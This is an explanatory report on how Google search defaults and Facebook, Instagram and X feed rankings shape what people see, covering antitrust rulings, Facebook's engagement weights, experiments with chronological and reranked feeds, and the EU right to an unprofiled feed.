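Few people use a search engine other than Google, though the company often points out that anyone who dislikes its ranking can do so for free. The court in *United States v. Google* found that many people don't know their browser has a default search engine or that they can change it. Others give up when they can't find the setting, especially on phones.

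Google paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers to be that default. These payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined. The arrangement with Apple was not exclusive at first. In 2005, fearing that Yahoo might replace it, Google offered Apple a share of advertising revenue for making Google the only default in Safari, Apple's browser. Apple asked for more freedom in 2009 and 2012, and Google refused. By 2022 Apple's share came to $20 billion a year, and the court found that the payments had helped keep Apple from building its own search engine.

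About half of American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts. Another 20% came through user-downloaded copies of Chrome, Google's browser. Google's share of searches rose to nearly 90% by 2020, while Bing had 6%. The court described a loop in which more searches bring more data, better results and more advertising revenue, which pays for the next round of defaults. Neeva, founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries itself, but it closed within four years of launching its search engine, partly because it could not get good distribution.

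In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), a Google vice president, writes that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to", and that Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose it for its quality. Mehta accepted that a company may win customers by offering a better product, but he objected to contracts that kept rivals out of the best distribution channel for years at a time and so denied them the data they needed to improve.

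Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment that December. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* gives their duration as six years. The main terms are:

- Google may keep paying to be the default, but its partners must be free to change the default every year and to set a different one for, say, private browsing.
- Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain data from its search index, and must share some of the data it collects from users.
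- For five years, Google must supply these competitors with search results and text advertisements. In the first year a competitor may use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries, and the limit then falls.

Companies that make generative AI products can qualify if they plan to compete in search. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome because he found the causal link between the contracts and the monopoly too weak to justify a sale. The government has not appealed that point. He also rejected an opt-out for publishers who didn't want Google to use their pages in its AI products.

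The remedies resemble the order against AP in 1945. In both cases a court gave competitors access to something that only a very large network could produce, and left the selection of content alone. The Google remedies may at first spread Google's selection further, since a rival that shows Google's results passes on Google's ranking under another name. Mehta wanted to give rivals time to build their own indexes, which is why the limit falls each year.

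It is unclear whether rivals can win users while Google can still pay for defaults. Mehta acknowledged that Google could outbid them and that partners would therefore tend to stay with it. He still declined to ban the payments, because a ban might hurt browser makers and phone companies, which might pass the harm on to consumers, and because AI companies had more money to compete than older search engines did. He offered to reconsider if competition didn't recover. Without a ban, the states argue in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". They and the federal government argue that Mehta should first have asked whether any remedy could work without a ban.

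Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause on some of the remedies. The government and the states appealed over the payments. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by 21 October, although both sides had asked for a date as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In the trial court, Google accuses the government of trying to extend the remedies beyond what Mehta intended.

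### Choice screens and paid trials

Other regulators have tried requiring Google to ask people which search engine they want. Under an April 2017 settlement with Russia's competition authority, Google had to show Android users in Russia a choice screen. Yandex, the leading Russian search engine, went from roughly 40% of searches on Android phones there to about half within two years. The screen offered people a familiar option, since most Russians already knew Yandex and many used it on their computers.

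This reversed Google's control, but it's much less clear that the Russian public gained influence. A law that took effect in 2017 made large news aggregators such as Yandex's legally responsible for stories that didn't come from state-registered media. Competition had moved users to an intermediary that the Russian government could control more easily.

European choice screens have done much less. After the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its Android contracts, Google introduced a screen on new Android phones and made rivals bid for places on it. It dropped the auction in 2021. The EU's Digital Markets Act brought further screens in 2024, and Cooper and Arnao (2026), in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services*, cite an analysis that found declines of less than 2% in the market shares of Google Search and Chrome. They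 want stronger intervention. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes the British plans for a screen, also describes the effects of earlier ones as modest and short-lived, but concludes that most users are content.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that helps explain why. More than 2,000 people took part over two weeks, according to Tech Brew (2025). The researchers required some Google users to choose a search engine, paid others to use Bing, and switched the default to Bing for a third group. In the January 2025 version of the paper, requiring a choice raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. Of those who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep using it afterward. Many of those whose default was changed never switched back.

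People evidently didn't stay with Google just because changing a setting was difficult, since removing that difficulty made little difference. According to the researchers' summary in ProMarket, Google does offer higher quality, but users overestimate its lead. They can correct that mistaken belief during a trial, whereas at a choice screen they still act on it. The result for changed defaults is harder to interpret, because people who stay with Bing may like it or may be as inattentive as they were with Google. In the researchers' model, removing all these obstacles would double Bing's market share but still leave it far behind, which supports Google's claim that many people prefer Google's search engine.

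The 2025 version also casts doubt on part of Mehta's approach because it estimates that giving Microsoft Google's click data would change market shares only slightly. But the participants were desktop users, and Google's position is strongest on phones. The model is also based on Bing, so its results may not apply well to a small company with almost no data. Mehta found that even a little data can help such companies a lot.

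Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has moved towards letting users try rival search services. It proposed a choice screen in January 2026 and published a revised version on 23 September, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*. Google would have to offer up to 12 search services on Android phones and in Chrome. Users could try a rival for at least a week before committing to it, and would be reminded of their choice once a year. The trial would be shorter than the one Allcott and colleagues tested, and users would not be paid to take part.

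AI assistants could also appear on the screen if they work properly as search tools. Several media groups had objected that the CMA did not regulate Google's own assistant, Gemini, as a search service. OpenAI replied that Google Search already runs on AI models, and since the January proposal Google had made it easier to move from a search into a conversation with AI. The CMA mostly agreed with OpenAI. The consultation closed on 9 October. Cooper and Arnao mainly criticised the January plan for still letting Google pay other companies to make it the default. The CMA's list of revisions does not mention those payments.

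## Facebook's News Feed and ranking by predicted engagement

Unlike Google's search engine, Facebook's News Feed ranks posts without a query from the user, so its software has to predict what will interest them. The feed began in 2006 as a list of friends' activity, but most of it now comes from accounts the user has never chosen to follow.

### The 2006 protest

Facebook users once had to visit a friend's profile to find out whether anything on it had changed. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, recalled in Fortune (2016) that people who posted something could not be sure anyone would see it. On 5 September 2006 Facebook launched the News Feed, which gathered changes to friends' profiles into one time-stamped list.

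A patient friend could already have found everything in the list, but many users hated it. Teller reported in *Facebook.com News Feeds Cause Dissent* that the main protest group reached 744,000 members in about a week, when Facebook had just over nine million users. That was about one user in twelve. Zuckerberg apologised and let people keep their own actions out of their friends' feeds, but he kept the feed. The change gave users some control over what Facebook showed others about them, much as Europeans later gained some control over Google searches for their names, but it gave them no more say over what Facebook showed them.

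Facebook later ordered the feed by predicted interest. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the company favoured likes and clicks in the early 2010s, which encouraged clickbait, and then promoted professional news outlets to counter it. By 2015 Facebook also counted how long people watched videos, because many enjoyed a video without liking or sharing it.

### Trending Topics and its editors

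For a while Facebook also employed people to handle news. In 2014 it added Trending, a short list of popular topics beside the feed, and a small team of curators wrote a description of each topic.

In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo quoted an unnamed former worker who said that Facebook's Trending Topics team "routinely suppressed" stories of interest to conservatives (Reuters, *Facebook 'Trending' Topics Bias Report Sparks Social Media Fury*, 2016). Republicans in Congress demanded more transparency, and Facebook said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of bias. Neither the anonymous accusation nor the company's investigation of itself settles whether the team suppressed these stories.

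On 26 August Facebook made Trending more automated. The company explained in *Search FYI* that it couldn't offer the feature to many more people if staff had to summarise every topic by hand. It also wanted to remove the potential for bias, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook changes 'Trending' feature to rely less on human editors*. The same day it dismissed 19 curators and seven copy editors, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*.

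Two days later, Trending was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The story collected 200,000 likes. The Washington Times (2016) noted that it misspelled Kelly's name in its second sentence. Facebook apologised on the Monday. Trending later featured a story from a site that promoted a hoax about the 9/11 attacks. The *Washington Post* began recording the Trending list every hour and found more fakes, but its records don't show how many the curators had let through. Still, the misspelling would have given an editor good reason to check the Kelly story.

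Removing the Kelly story from Trending didn't stop it from spreading. Poynter (2016) found an almost identical version, posted on 10 September, with 13,000 reactions. In January 2017 Facebook began showing everyone in a region the same Trending topics, and in June 2018 it dropped Trending.

The curators had been easy to accuse of bias because a colleague could describe their choices to a reporter. After the curators left, Facebook's engineers still decided what counted as a trend, but the company could present the result as neutral.

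### How the score works

Engagement ranking orders a feed by the predicted chance that the user will like, comment on, share or otherwise respond to each post. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, describe how Facebook did this, using internal documents. Whenever someone refreshed the feed, the software gave each post a single score for that user and sorted the posts by score. In simplified form, the calculation is:

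score = P(like) × w(like) + P(reshare) × w(reshare) + P(comment) × w(comment) + …

P is the predicted probability that the user will take the action, and w is the weight, the number of points the action is worth. Machine learning models estimate the probabilities from more than 10,000 signals, while people at Facebook choose the weights.

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised the feed around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment was worth five, and a "significant" comment was worth 30. Suppose the software is comparing two posts for the same user:

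| Action and weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Like (1) | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 |
| Reshare (5) | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 |
| Long comment (30) | 0.002 × 30 = 0.06 | 0.02 × 30 = 0.60 |
| Score | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Post B scores much higher than post A, although the user is far more likely to like A. If Facebook gave a comment one point instead of 30, A would score about 0.25 and B would score 0.20, so A would come first even though the predictions about the user would be the same.

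According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook also multiplied the points by 0.5 when the people interacting were only members of the same group, and by 0.3 when they were strangers. A long comment from a stranger was therefore still worth nine points. A comment counted as long if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "You should be ashamed of yourself" would have qualified.

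Facebook settled on the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and found that they cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many put little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook's data scientists also looked at experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore partly measured how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, not only how meaningful people found it.

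### What staff found after the 2018 change

Zuckerberg said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, but he justified it by citing research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for them than interacting with friends. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) found a second motive in the company's documents. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

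The change mostly worked by the company's own measures, slowing the decline in comments and generally increasing the number of daily users. The documents conflict on time spent, with Hagey and Horwitz reporting a fall and a 2019 research note seen by Metz showing a rise.

By the summer of 2018, many users were telling Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but a Facebook analysis that November supported his complaint. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the researcher found the same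 pattern when checking 13 other popular publishers and sites.

Political parties had also noticed the effects of the new ranking. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team blamed it for their shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

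The parties' accounts are weak evidence of how much the ranking changed politics, since a party running a negative campaign has an obvious reason to blame Facebook. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. The incentive itself is harder to dispute, because the original definition gave a stranger's insult as many points as a stranger's condolences.

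A part of the formula called "downstream MSI" raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it, so a user could see a post partly because of how strangers were likely to react to it. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares.

### Cutting the weights

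Over the next three years Facebook reduced several of the weights:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Emoji reactions fall from five points to four |
| Spring 2020 | Downstream MSI no longer counts for civic and health posts |
| 2020 | Emoji reactions fall to 1.5 points |
| September 2020 | "Angry" falls to zero, "love" and "sad" rise to two, and single-character comments stop counting |
| January 2021 | The maximum weight for live video falls from 600 to 60 after the Capitol riot |

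Facebook argued longest over how much weight to give the angry reaction. In 2019 data scientists found that it was much more common on political and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed reducing its weight that year, but the company decided not to treat some emotions differently from others. In 2020 further research showed that people disliked receiving angry reactions, even from friends. Public relations also played a part. A planning document from that July records a discussion with the communications team about whether a weight of zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend.

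After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Other weights changed at about the same time, so the cut may not explain all of the change. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that coverage singled out anger when all five new emojis had received the same weight. The totals support this objection. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so at equal weights love added about 25 times as many points. The angry reaction still mattered because it was concentrated on the worst posts.

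When staff proposed extending the 2020 cut in downstream MSI to other kinds of post, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook's internal document *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a month-long test in countries at risk of violence, excluding the United States. One group of users would get a feed ranked without downstream MSI, and two others would get limits on how fast or how far reshares could travel. Staff liked these measures partly because nobody had to judge individual posts. But Zuckerberg's condition meant that they could correct the ranking widely only if engagement didn't fall much. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

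### How newsrooms adapted

The 2018 change also moved publishers down the feed. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would favour posts likely to start conversations between people. In the first half of that year, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13%, ABC News's by 12% and Breitbart's by 46%, compared with the previous six months. These figures cover traffic from all sources, so the change may not explain the whole decline. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the change was the final straw after years of shifting policies.

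Publishers who stayed had to guess what the ranking favoured. For *Negotiated Autonomy*, Peterson-Salahuddin and Diakopoulos interviewed 18 American journalists and editors about these guesses, which the researchers call "folk theories". The theories affected editorial decisions, but journalists weighed them against their own sense of what was newsworthy and their wish to decide for themselves.

Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common each response is, and journalists may prefer to describe themselves as independent. They may have absorbed a policy from traffic figures without being given orders, as Warren Breed's reporters absorbed one from an editor's corrections. BuzzFeed's staff seem to have had less room to negotiate. Peretti wrote that they felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

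### From friends' posts to recommended videos

Facebook's attempt to put friends first didn't last. By September 2018 it had identified 11 countries where it mixed its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric with more video, and in early 2019 its ranking team concluded that MSI no longer got people to open the app more often. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, built its main feed from predictions of what each user would watch, regardless of who had posted it. Facebook's parent company (renamed Meta in 2021) copied TikTok's short-video format as Reels, first on Instagram in 2020 and then on Facebook.

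The scale of the change became clear in an antitrust case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta of monopolising social networking among friends. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. His opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), gives these figures for American users, mostly from January 2025:

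| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent viewing friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Friends' original posts as a share of the main feed | under 15% | 5% |
| Friends' share of time, compared with early 2023 | down almost a quarter | down more than a third |
| Reels' share of time, compared with early 2023 | more than doubled | more than tripled |

The FTC argued that Meta had neglected friends' posts because its users had nowhere else to go. Boasberg answered that friends were posting less. People had moved their conversations to group chats, their lists of Facebook friends had gone stale, and faster phone networks had made video easy to watch. Better AI could search billions of posts for something more interesting than news from an old classmate. According to an internal Instagram presentation, the app was running out of friends' posts to show.

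Boasberg also relied on Meta's experiments. When Facebook increased or reduced friends' content by 20%, the time people spent on it barely changed. Instagram users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app than a control group without it. He concluded that Meta was giving people what they wanted, even though they said in surveys that they wanted more content from their friends.

That conclusion treats time spent as a better guide to what people want than their answers. This may be reasonable in an antitrust case, but time spent doesn't show that people would choose the same feed if they could set its goal. The first experiment is also consistent with indifference, since people who spend the same time either way haven't shown that they prefer content from strangers.

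The ranking itself may have helped reduce how much friends posted. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that good ranking leaves little reason not to add a friend one doesn't care about, because that person's posts rarely appear. In the employee's account, friend lists then fill up with acquaintances, and people share fewer personal things with them. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the trend towards group chats would probably have reduced public posting anyway. But if the employee was partly right, Meta helped create its own later need for strangers' videos.

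Meta now also uses friends' interactions to recommend videos made by other people. According to sysdesign-wiki, a third-party summary of engineering posts, Meta described a feature called Friend Bubbles in March 2026. It marks Reels that a user's friends have interacted with, and uses a machine-learned score of how close two people are to decide which friends' interactions to show. In 2018, MSI used fixed multipliers for such relationships, whereas AI now helps estimate who a user's close friends are as well as what the user will watch.

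### Who controls the feed

Meta's executives and engineers control selection by deciding what the software predicts and how much each prediction counts. Their rule is precise, but users can't inspect it. The public learned the 2018 weights because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, took internal documents to regulators and Congress in 2021. Even staff could struggle to explain the rankings. One employee wrote a post lamenting the loss of an internal tool that had helped show why a post ranked where it did.

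The feed has always depended on its users, and this gave them influence in 2017. When they commented and posted less, Facebook changed its ranking to win them back. This is an example of implicit alignment, although the users hadn't planned it and the new ranking served many of them badly. Recommended videos weaken this kind of influence, because Meta can show people videos from strangers if their friends stop posting. Meta can also do without news publishers, as it showed by blocking news in Canada in 2023. It still needs people to make and watch videos, but viewers contribute just by watching, so they can't withhold their contribution while using the app.

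Users can leave Facebook, and this threat has changed it more than their complaints have. A protest in 2006 led Facebook to add privacy settings, while competition from TikTok led Meta to rebuild both its main apps. But people who left for TikTok still get a feed ranked by engagement, since they spend more than 70% of their time there on its recommended feed.

Users could also stay on Facebook with the ranking switched off. According to the 2018 presentation, usage fell immediately wherever Facebook had tried this, so the company has little reason to make an unranked feed the default.

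## Switching feed ranking off: experiments and the European right to an unprofiled feed

Switching off a feed's ranking reduces usage and might also undo the ranking's effects on what people see and believe. Researchers have tested this on Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter). A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, quickly changes what people see. The two main experiments did not find that switching the ranking off changes people's political opinions, but one of them found that switching it on does.

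European law gives users the right to a feed that isn't based on a profile of them. A Dutch court ordered Meta to make that option easy to find and to stop resetting users' choice.

### The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to test chronological feeds during the 2020 American presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw a chronological feed, while the other participants kept the normal ranking.

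According to the research team's own summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Switching off the ranking therefore cut their time by about a fifth. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

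The chronological feed also changed the mix of posts:

| Type of content | Average share of feed | Change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | up 15.2% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | up 4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | up 68.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | up 22.1% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | down 43% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | no decrease |

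These are relative changes, so untrustworthy sources would rise from 2.6% of a Facebook feed to about 4.4%. Facebook's ranking apparently showed users less content from untrustworthy sources but more uncivil content, and switching it off removed both effects.

Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, on how far apart people were on the issues, or on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. Fortune (2023) reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, said there was "little evidence" against key features of the company's platforms. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, were more cautious. They said that changing the ranking for a few months was unlikely to change attitudes, but that they didn't know why. Three months may have been too short,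 and people had already used these platforms for years and had other sources of information.

The participants' friends also stayed on ranked feeds during the experiment. A friend could find a post through the ranking and share it, and the post would then appear in a participant's chronological feed. We therefore can't tell from the results what would happen if nobody's feed were ranked.

Two related experiments made narrower changes to Facebook's feed. One removed every reshared post for three months. This cut the proportion of political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but people also knew less about the news, because reshares had brought them more reliable stories than unreliable ones. The other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a detectable effect on polarisation.

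Meta could reject the academics' designs only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it could not censor their findings. Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had influenced the agenda in ways that made the researchers less independent.

### Meta's emergency measures

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) questions the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison. It points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment. The changes were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election, and the 2023 paper did not report them.

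Bagchi and colleagues used another set of Facebook data to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to the table's figure of 68.8% more in the chronological feed.

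By a rough calculation, if the emergency measures cut untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would have contained about 22% less of it than the chronological feed, rather than 41% less. The correction would be smaller because the measures covered only about the last seven of the experiment's 13 weeks. But false stories may also have surged after the election and hidden part of the measures' effect, which would make the correction larger. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Facebook's ranking probably did reduce content from unreliable sources in late 2020, but its effect in normal times was probably smaller than the 2023 paper suggests.

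The dispute matters less for the findings on attitudes, but it does affect them. The emergency measures may have made Facebook's ranked feed milder than usual when the experiment compared it with the chronological feed.

The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what they did. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it and change it back afterwards. They don't show that Meta did this to influence the study. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) makes the same objection to newer research and adds that this research counted as trustworthy any source that Meta's detection system had missed.

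### Switching X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues could test only the effect of switching ranking off, because their participants already had ranked feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching it both on and off, without X's cooperation. In 2023 X let its users choose between "For you", a ranked feed that includes accounts they don't follow, and "Following", a chronological feed of accounts they do. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

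Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 76% had started on the ranked feed, which was X's default. The other 24% had started on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

| Outcome | Switched to the ranked feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
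|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

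An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small, but it appeared after only seven weeks of use. Among people who started on the chronological feed, about 20% of those who stayed there thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who moved to the ranked feed. Most of the change was among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes, which agrees with the Meta experiment. A shortage of participants doesn't explain why switching it off and switching it on had different effects, because about three times as many people had started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one.

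To find out what the ranking promoted, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the ranked one. Liberal posts rose less, from 32% to 33%, but were still the larger group. The biggest political change was in who was posting, with news organisations falling from 26.7% of posts to 11.3% and political activists rising from 21.5% to 27.3%. X's ranking thus gave much less space to newsrooms, where editors still choose what to publish, and more to activists.

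Gauthier and colleagues think the effects last because the ranked feed changes whom people follow. Participants who moved to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so these activists' posts would still appear if participants later switched back. The researchers found that these participants' chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who left the ranked feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

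If this explanation is right, ranking still influences a chronological feed, because it affected which accounts users came across and chose to follow. This would also help explain why quitting a platform can have effects that switching off its ranking doesn't, since quitting also removes the followed accounts. In an earlier experiment, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. A similar study before the 2020 election suggested a drop in support for Trump, but the effect fell short of the researchers' own threshold for significance.

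The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Nobody in the X experiment switched the ranking on and then off again, so the explanation combines results from two different groups. People who had already chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and heavier users of X. Adjusting for those differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. The list of followed accounts was available for only 2,387 participants. The results also describe only one platform, under one owner, in the summer of 2023, and X can change its ranking at any time.

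The experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people, whereas a law or a new default could change everyone's. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. Simulated users made an average of 1.5 fewer retweets each and spread them more evenly among the accounts they followed, though engagement rose in about a third of the simulated cases. The model let users see only accounts they had already retweeted, so it can't show how they would find new ones.

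### Re-ordering posts with a browser extension

A chronological feed removes both the good and bad effects of ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried a narrower change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their experiment, later published in *Science*, kept X's ranked feed but moved one kind of post within it.

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. They installed a browser extension that worked in several steps:

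1. When a participant opened the "For you" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server.
2. The server picked out posts about politics or social issues.
3. A large language model checked each of these posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence.
4. If a post expressed at least four of the eight, the system classed it as polarising.
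5. The server sent the feed back in a new order, after a delay of about three seconds when the participant first opened it.

For the first three days, the extension changed nothing so researchers could measure each person's usual feed. In the following week, it pushed polarising posts far down one group's feeds, which cut the group's exposure to them by 91%. In a separate experiment, it added such posts to people's feeds and increased their exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a control group whose feed stayed in its original order.

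Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it can't show how long the changes lasted. The estimates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero.

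Participants felt less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer polarising posts, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X. The researchers found no significant change in the time people spent there or in how often they liked and reshared posts, although a larger study might detect a small one.

Piccardi and colleagues' experiment suggests that ranking can affect hostility between parties even if switching it off doesn't. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed reduced incivility but showed more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of only the posts they suspected of causing hostility.

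*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge (2026)* tested the idea on a larger scale, with 9,386 social media users and five ranking algorithms. Four were designed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to improve knowledge of the news. The project reports that polarisation fell without a loss of engagement. If that holds more widely, Meta's fear that better ranking must reduce engagement may be exaggerated.

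None of this by itself gives users control. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, researchers chose the eight attitudes and the threshold of four, a language model applied them, and most participants couldn't tell that anything had changed. A platform could use the same technique to make people angrier, as one half of the experiment showed. The extension does show that outsiders can change a ranking without the platform's help, at least in a web browser.

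### Article 38 and *Bits of Freedom v. Meta*

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves the choice to users. Three of its articles matter most for ranking:

- **Article 27** requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. If a platform lets users choose between rankings, it must make the choice directly and easily accessible.
- **Article 38** requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling.
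- **Article 25** bans designs that manipulate users or undermine their ability to choose freely.

An unprofiled feed does not have to be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, according to Verdict's *TikTok announces new features to appease EU Digital Services Act*. Such a feed ignores the user's own history but still favours whatever holds other people's attention. The law also does not entitle users to a feed designed for another goal, such as showing a wider range of views.

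A platform can also offer the option but make it hard to use. Meta's auditors at the accounting firm EY inspected Facebook and reported that the choice was "directly and easily accessible". *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) criticises such audits for overlooking how people experience the controls.

A Dutch court reached a different conclusion from EY's. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, a few weeks before a Dutch parliamentary election. Facebook and Instagram had unprofiled feeds, but users had trouble finding them, and each app went back to the profiled feed when someone reopened the app or moved to another section. On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that having to choose again each time "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy" (quoted in Fabbri 2026, *Ineffective by design*). It ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices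 and make the option easy to reach, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Meta argued that the order should apply only until the election, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that the two arguments together would have meant no change at all. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the ruling came too late for the election that had made it urgent.

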